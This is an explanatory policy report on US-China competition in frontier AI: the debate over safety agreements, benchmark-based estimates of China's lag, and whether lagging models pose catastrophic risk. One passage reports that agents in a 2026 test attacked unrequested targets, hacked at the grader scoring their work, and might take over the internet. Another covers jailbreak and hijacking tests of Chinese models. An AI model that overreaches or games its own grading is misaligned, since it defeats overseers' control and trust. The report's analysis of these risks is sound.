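# US-China competition in frontier AI: does China's capability lag weaken the case for joint safety agreements?

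## What is the disagreement about?

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. People who work on AI policy disagree about what follows from that gap. Some conclude that the United States has little need for a safety agreement with China, or that it should widen its lead before seeking one. Others answer that a model can be dangerous without being the most capable, and that a disaster starting in either country could reach both. The question became practical in May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI.

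### Who builds the models, and with what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model stops being a frontier model when newer ones overtake it, though it keeps every ability it had. The leader is the country or developer with the most capable models, and the follower is the one behind it. The capability lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level of capability.

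The main American developers of frontier AI are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Meta and xAI also compete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, along with one Chinese company, DeepSeek. The Chinese field has grown since then. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, by Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses two more developers, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came so close to American models. Alibaba, another large Chinese developer, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

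Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model responds well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet, so it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. An open-weight model, often loosely called "open source", is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Most American frontier models are closed. Chinese developers release almost all of theirs openly, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because they want the models widely embedded in infrastructure at home and abroad. That may be changing. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers,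 describes them in its policy paper *2028* (2026) as starting to keep their best models to themselves.

Developers in both countries need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, to train models, run the experiments that lead to better training methods, and serve customers. Chips used for one of these jobs are not available for the others. US export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the most advanced chips and to the tools for making them. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, puts China's own output of AI computing power in 2026 at about 2 percent of that of American firms in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that Chinese developers can get round the controls by buying chips through gaps in the rules, renting them remotely, or smuggling them. Chinese companies also practise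 distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. American developers face bottlenecks too. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to ultimately limit AI progress, and think that China may have the advantage in some of these.

### Three kinds of danger

Misuse means people using a model to do harm. The debate about agreements centres on non-state actors, such as terrorist networks, criminal organisations and lone individuals. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* describes how a model could give them abilities that once required a military organisation. Hundreds or thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) could search a bank or a power company for security flaws in parallel and write code to exploit the ones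 they find. A model without adequate safeguards could also guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, from finding the materials to dispersing the pathogen. Difficulty with dispersal would otherwise hold many attackers back.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. In a milder incident in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Xiao says an open Chinese model built by Z.ai helped people contain the agents. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same disposition could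 take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Xiao describes how military escalation could start without a criminal or a runaway system. An AI system gives a false warning, misidentifies something, or carries out an unintended cyber operation, and the other government mistakes the error for an attack. With little time and little trust, it retaliates. Chan notes that a third party could deliberately set off the same sequence by disguising an attack as another country's. Arbel and Tokson see a danger in the competition itself, because a state that believes its rival is close to a weapon that would neutralise its defences might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, while it still can.

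### The argument from lag

The case that China's lag weakens the need for an agreement has three premises:

1. The follower cannot yet build dangerous systems.
2. The leader can therefore manage the danger alone.
3. An agreement would cost the leader its advantage.

If all three hold, the United States would give up something valuable in an agreement and get little safety in return.

Writers usually leave the opening premise unstated, but events in April 2026 show its appeal. Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their software. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who complained that the other side had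 "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening its swords. On this picture, an American company held the dangerous model and decided what to do with it.

This leads easily to the idea of managing the danger alone. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that American companies can all be put under the same law, but no one has authority over both the United States and China. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might be able to spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, neither could spare the six months. Anthropic's 2026 paper also warns that, in level competition, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate.

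Dodge and Hochberg defend the premise about cost most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that because China is behind in both models and hardware, it gains from any rule that slows everyone else while it tries to speed up. They also expect the burden to fall on the United States alone, because American courts would enforce a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. Trump has made a related argument about regulation at home, saying that stricter rules could let China overtake the United States (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a military context, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Alignment is the match between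 what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.

### The reply

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Danger depends on absolute capability, not on rank.
2. The follower reaches the same capability within months.
3. The harm crosses borders in both directions.

If these hold, each country has a stake in how the other builds, tests and releases its models, whichever of them is ahead.

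The premise about absolute capability rests on a danger threshold, a level of capability at which a model could cause or enable a catastrophe, whoever built it. A model that can guide an amateur to a working pathogen is still dangerous after a better model appears. Amodei, who wants the United States to keep its lead, reasoned similarly about open weights in his ChinaTalk interview. He cared most about how powerful a model is, and a weak one did not concern him whether or not its developer released the weights.

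Arbel and Tokson cite OpenAI's o1 to show how quickly followers can catch up. OpenAI used o1 in September 2024 to show that models improve greatly when they reason at length before answering. It said little about its methods, but DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson explain that followers catch up because knowledge leaks: researchers publish, companies release weights, rivals distil models, spies steal secrets, and developers learn where to look simply by hearing that a method works. Mythos fits their account and the argument from lag equally well. *Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, cites the belief of Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers would match Mythos's abilities within six to twelve months.

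Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that a cyber incident can spread through third countries, shared software and global supply chains, so Washington and Beijing share an interest in containing it. Chan describes another cross-border risk, "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive AI system in either country. Strict safeguards in one country therefore do limited good while the other's are loose.

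The two arguments conflict less directly than the lists suggest, because the follower could be unable to build dangerous systems now and still build them within months. In that case, the dispute is over whether the leader can do anything lasting about the danger in the meantime. None of the three premises in the reply answers the objection that the leader would lose its advantage under an agreement. Zhang and Du do answer it, by arguing that the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing its own development. Dodge and Hochberg, however, are attacking arms control, so much of the disagreement depends on what each side means by an agreement.

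### From a hotline to a treaty

A safety agreement could take several forms. Among the least demanding is an incident channel, a standing line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. A Cold War precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Xiao would start with something smaller, named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

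An exchange of methods requires a little more. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and limit the risks, without bargaining. They borrow the idea of "AI safety in parallel" from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). As they interpret it, each country adopts the precautions it thinks wise for its own reasons, regardless of what the other does. Two governments can also declare a policy together on that basis. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made his country's restraint conditional on the other's.

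Further along the range, restraint becomes mutual. The governments might set red lines, meaning uses of AI that both rule out. They might also attempt coordinated pacing, in which developers or states slow frontier development together under agreed conditions. Amodei makes this the last of three steps, after outside evaluators working inside each company and common limits among companies in democratic countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, designed to work without trust. The range ends with a binding treaty with verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the other is complying. Dodge and Hochberg direct most of their criticism at this option, though they also dismiss looser multilateral frameworks as "a diversion at best".

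### Three claims about lag

People often conflate three conclusions that China's lag can support: that it removes the shared risk, that it makes an agreement less urgent, and that it changes the terms each side will accept.

The strongest claim is that China's lag removes the shared risk, and some of the firmest advocates of an American lead reject it. McGuire, who wants much tighter export controls, grants that a biological weapon made with AI by a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both countries, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of the most advanced capabilities, but they deny that an agreement with Beijing would do so.

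On urgency, someone can fully accept that the danger is shared and still think that a lead lets the United States postpone an agreement while it puts its own systems in order. How far this holds depends on the length of the lag and where the danger threshold lies. A two-year lag leaves room for Amodei's six months of safety work, but a four-month lag does not. *Before parity* argues that a short lag is a reason to act soon, because Washington has little time to shape the rules before China catches up.

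The claim about terms concerns bargaining, and its supporters disagree about whether a larger lag would make China more or less willing to negotiate. McGuire thinks Beijing will accept no real limits while it believes it can catch up, but would negotiate to get limits on American AI if the gap were eighteen or twenty-four months. *Before parity* draws on the Soviet precedent to suggest that credible talks on control may have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

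## How far behind is China, and what does "months behind" measure?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models from a few weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ mostly because analysts compare different models, use different tests, and convert score differences into time in different ways. Broad measures of ability mostly put the gap at four to eight months, while tests of everyday coding and office work show a smaller gap.

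### From scores to months

Measuring a lag requires a scale that can compare models released years apart. A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) rarely stays useful that long. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* lists four benchmarks that defined the state of the art in 2023, when simple multiple-choice questions could still separate strong models from weak ones. Once every good model answers nearly all the questions correctly, the scores bunch at the top and the test can no longer distinguish between those models.

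Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks, usually with item response theory, a method from exam research. The AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because this method estimates difficulty as well as ability, analysts can add harder tests later without discarding the old scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a similar method. Its scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

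To measure the gap in months, an analyst finds when the leader passed the follower's best score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3 in the data Epoch AI used that September. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6. The American frontier passed K3's score between those two releases, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind at launch.

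That range ignores the error in the scores. Epoch's 90 percent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Repeating the look-back at each end of that interval, with the American scores treated as exact, gives a lag of about three to seven months. (This lag is calculated here from Epoch's figures; Epoch did not publish it.) Much of the disagreement between published estimates would fit within the uncertainty about this one model.

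The look-back measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. A bigger limitation, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains, is that it does not show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capabilities, and it does not change when the leader leaps ahead. For a danger threshold, the forward-looking lag matters more because it is the time between an American company building a dangerous model and a Chinese company matching it.

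A forward-looking lag can only be forecast until a Chinese model catches up, but past lags can be calculated from Epoch's table. From September 2024 to February 2026, American models set ten successive records that a Chinese model later beat. The lag averaged six and a half months, ranging from just under four months for an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to more than nine for OpenAI's o3. These figures are also new calculations from Epoch's data, and they slightly understate China's lag because they omit three later records that no Chinese model had beaten by mid-August 2026.

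Scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April 2026. If the overall Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model would reach Mythos's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. If Moonshot's own trend continues, Moonshot would reach that score in December 2026, less than nine months after the announcement.

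### The main estimates

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which compared the best Chinese and American models for every day from 2023 to about the end of 2025. It counted scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4.

CAISI's estimate is close to that average. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and found it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Epoch's index also places the two models close together, with V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150. But V4 Pro was not China's best model on that index that week, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.0 a few days earlier. CAISI's estimate is therefore well supported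 for V4 Pro but slightly overstates China's lag.

In July, the release of Kimi K3 started a public argument about the size of the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and that K3 had just beaten the top American models in a front-end coding test. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Scaling01 showed that the estimate depends on the index, so both sides could cite real numbers. On the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored between two American models released 37 and 49 days earlier, which put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent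 of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. That seems right, and it makes the index a poor guide to whether a model has reached dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity.

The newest general estimate is from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, that keeps scores comparable over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, because it scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The same calculation gives 64 days for 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 52 days for 23 October, when *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) says Moonshot began selling access. The model's lag depends on the date chosen, even though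 its score is the same, because a look-back lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Several of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Epoch notes that the two comparisons are nearly the same, because almost all leading Chinese models are open and the frontier American models are closed. Exceptions include Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offered only as a service, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier.

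| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and US models, Epoch index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
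| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed frontier, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 93 days |

Other widely quoted figures are percentages, which do not convert into months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in user-preference ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. On a rating of about 1,500, 2.7 percent is roughly 40 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 40-point lead wins about 56 percent of the votes, a difference users would barely notice. The ratings also barely measure whether a model could design a pathogen, because users seldom ask it to.

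### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI also compared open-weight with closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. But on Epoch's trend, the frontier is rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, by this report's calculation, a gain of 8 points should take almost seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Epoch randomly redraws its benchmark results many times, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates every model's score each time. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these redraws, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. This test is generous because a model can pass it while probably being worse. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to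 six months.

The remaining month probably arises because progress comes in steps. The trend is a smooth line, but the real frontier stays flat until a company releases a better model. A follower's score usually falls between the scores of two American releases, and Epoch measures the lag from the later release. For Kimi K3, this gives a lag of 4.4 months rather than 5.3.

Small changes in the lag deserve little weight, because Epoch's scores shift as results come in. In Epoch's September data, the top model's score rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026. That is an unusually fast pace of about 20 points a year, at which 8 points takes less than five months. In the data behind the May estimate, the same two models were only 5.9 points apart, which is almost exactly the normal pace. Six months is the better reading of the May study for estimating when China will have a given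 capability, because "not provably worse" is a lower bar than "as good".

### What a month is worth

A month of lag now represents more capability than it used to. According to Epoch, the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models such as o1 arrived in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. A seven-month lag equaled about 3.5 points under the old trend and equals about 8 under the new one, so China could stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability.

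A lag in months can be converted into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If Chinese models follow the same curve later, a seven-month lag means that American models handle tasks 3.85 times as long (2 to the power 7/3.6), and a three-month lag means 1.8 times as long. METR's figures put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, so a model seven months behind would manage about 7 hours, and one three months behind about 15. METR did not make these comparisons itself.

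The ratio matters commercially and perhaps militarily, but it matters less for a danger threshold. If a dangerous task takes a skilled person five hours, both followers in the example can already do it about as reliably as METR's measure requires.

### What public scores miss

Public rankings leave out models that companies have not released. Scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though possibly not to the final version. In Epoch's September data, no public model passed Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Counting from 24 February instead would add about two months to China's lag at that level. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but outsiders don't know how good they are. Scaling01 believes that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could hide perhaps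 another month of their lead.

Developers also tune models to well-known tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found that it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it included some that developers could not study in advance. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between languages, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Tuning may not explain all of the wider gap, since PortBench is also harder and leaves more room for strong models to pull ahead. But Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suspects that tuning is the cause.

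Moonshot's published results for Kimi K3 show how much the choice of tests can matter. Scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Outside testers found K3's performance much more uneven. It was at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips, but it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testers, put K3 significantly below the newest American models in cybersecurity.

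These omissions mostly make the lag look shorter than it is. The most obvious error that makes it look longer is testing only one Chinese model, as CAISI did, when another Chinese developer has a better one.

### What sets the size of the gap

Compute is the clearest American advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. McGuire's figure of 2 percent is lower because he counts only what China itself produces in a year, relative to American firms. The difference shows how heavily Chinese developers depend on foreign chips. Benchmarks miss part of the effect of a chip shortage. As scaling01 points out, the number of copies of a model each country could run would matter in a real contest.

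Chinese companies have eased their chip shortage by renting chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

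That forecast is about release dates, but it also affects the lag, because a look-back lag grows between releases. Suppose Moonshot were China's only developer and each of its models arrived 64 days behind, as K3.1 Pro did. With six months between releases, the lag would average about five months and peak at about eight. With twelve months between them, it would average about eight and peak at about fourteen. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Moonshot. In reality, rivals would release some models in between, though the same rule covers them, and a company short of chips would probably also be further behind at each release.

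Distillation works in the other direction. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of collecting millions of exchanges with American models to use as training data, Axios reports. Scaling01 looked for signs of this in the scores and found that since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain this, but so would the fact that copying a known direction is easier than finding a new one, or that the index rewards skills that are easy to train for. Scaling01 does not claim to separate these causes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak cybersecurity results as support for the accusation. This inference is plausible because American developers block many hacking requests, which would leave fewer good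 answers to copy. But the evidence is indirect, and a model that was trained less on hacking would also score poorly.

If distillation matters a great deal, China's progress depends on American releases. Chinese developers cannot learn from the outputs of a model they cannot query, so either a crackdown on copying or a decision by American labs to keep models internal would lengthen the lag.

Evidence about talent is thinner. Scaling01 simply assumes that American companies have more of it. But when CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in late 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at their country's frontier. In the first seven months of 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai traded the top Chinese score on Epoch's index, so a setback at any one of them would have done China little harm.

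### Is the gap closing or widening?

Several series show the gap closing. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told Chan and Castillo, in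 *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), that the American lead was "narrow and fragile".

The percentages are the weakest of this evidence, because scores with a ceiling converge as all models approach it. Other series are less encouraging for China. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) finds that the gap in cybersecurity "has broadly held" since July. Scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on Epoch's.

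The leader also seems to be speeding up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026. Epoch's earlier trend line was at 168 that week, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. On Raschka's scale, it scored 368 to K3.1 Pro's 337. His 93-day figure doesn't reflect that lead because the look-back stops at the older Fable 5.1. The chip rule and the action against distillation could widen the gap. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

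The argument that the gap is closing rests on measurements, while the argument that it is widening rests mostly on forecasts. The forecasts may still be right, because the chip rule had been in force for only two weeks when Raschka made his calculation, and Moonshot had finished K3.1 Pro before the rule took effect. If the rule works, the effect will show up in the Chinese models of 2027.

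## Can a developer that is behind still cause a catastrophe?

A developer that is behind can still cause a catastrophe if its models become dangerous before defences are ready. The evidence for this is strongest in cybersecurity, where open Chinese models have taken roughly three to seven months to match abilities that first appeared in closed American ones. It is weaker in biology, because published tests mostly measure whether a model will answer dangerous questions, and seldom whether its answers would work. The lag gives defenders time, and for some dangers a few months may be enough.

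### The threshold argument

A follower reaches the danger threshold in a given field later than the leader, by the length of its lag. If the leader reaches the threshold in January and the lag is seven months, the follower reaches it in August. With a lag of fourteen months, it does so the following March. The follower's model can then do as much harm as the leader's could in January, even though the leader has a better model by then.

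Defences can change the outcome. Suppose the leader takes s months to warn the people who need to act, and they then need D months to prepare. After the follower reaches T, the world stays unprotected against its model for

s + D − L months,

or for no time at all if the result is zero or less. With a one-month delay, a four-month repair and a seven-month lag, defenders finish two months early. If the repair takes 18 months, the exposure lasts a year, and doubling the lag still leaves five months of it. These numbers are only illustrative. In general, a lag removes a danger when the warning is prompt and the defence is quick, and otherwise it shortens the exposure.

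The argument holds only if a level such as T exists, the follower keeps advancing until it reaches it, and defences are still unfinished when it does.

A fixed danger threshold, T, is easiest to doubt in cybersecurity, because an attacker's success depends partly on the defenders' tools. A model that finds software flaws does less harm once defenders with a better model have found and fixed the same flaws. The level of capability that is dangerous therefore rises as defences improve, so a developer's rank does matter in cybersecurity. Biology offers less of this protection, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can.

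This argument assumes that the follower will keep improving. A chip shortage could slow Chinese developers, but that would only increase their lag, L. To remove the danger, the shortage would have to keep them below the dangerous capability level, T, permanently. There is little sign of that so far, since Chinese models have kept surpassing earlier American records.

People who agree that a lagging developer could cause a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to negotiate with it or try to hold it back. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities" and calls their systems a serious and growing threat to American security. The remedy its author proposes in a later CNAS (2026) commentary is to "go on offense against China's AI developers".

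### What the follower's models can already do

In July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI published two tests of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. In ExploitBench, the model tries to turn known flaws into working attacks, using 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Its score counts the milestones it reaches, the highest of which is control of the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 made ten attempts.

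The comparison included GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that had been the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. The Decoder gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
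| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | none | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was clearly well behind the leaders at exploit development. Its network test result is harder to dismiss, because it finished the test once. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. They also warned that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

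With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker can try more than once. If the true rate were 10 percent, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 65 percent of the time. Cost would deter few people, since AISI estimated that a network attempt of the same maximum length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a real network, however, early failures might alert defenders.

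A criminal would also find the American lead smaller than the table shows. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability, but the versions on sale keep those safeguards on. K3's safeguards were active during the tests and did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A criminal might therefore get more practical help from K3, even though it is the weaker model. These tests did not measure that.

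The first model to complete the network attack was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. UK AISI found that it could carry out attacks in several stages and exploit flaws on its own, work that would take human professionals days. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was next, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. K3, a Chinese model, first completed the attack in July, about three months after Mythos Preview was announced, though the best American models had become much more reliable at it by then.

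In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December, it had reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, about five months after Mythos 5 was introduced and seven months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too risky to offer the public. This is the best evidence for the threshold argument, because one company withheld a class of model and another put a comparable one online while still behind.

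None of these tests shows that a model could cause a catastrophe. When GPT-5.5 was tested, every model had failed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, the kind of target that matters most in an attack on electricity or water supplies. The evidence indicates a serious danger to poorly defended organisations, but a catastrophe would require attacks on many of them at once or on a better-protected target.

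### Do safeguards make up for the capability?

A capable model does less harm if it refuses malicious requests. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 percent of the requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 percent. The testers also hid malicious instructions in material the models handled as agents. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models.

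According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights on its own computers, so the result leaves out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The 94 percent figure is therefore a good measure of what someone who downloads the model would get, but a less fair measure of how carefully DeepSeek runs its service.

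Newer Chinese models do better in some ways. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, both on their own and when combined with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. It also resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to respond more to stated malicious intent than to the harm the work could do.

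GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in CAISI's test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not measure accuracy, so the results don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. Other evidence suggests that models can provide useful knowledge. Anthropic found that within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a written test of troubleshooting virology experiments. But a written test is weak evidence of whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

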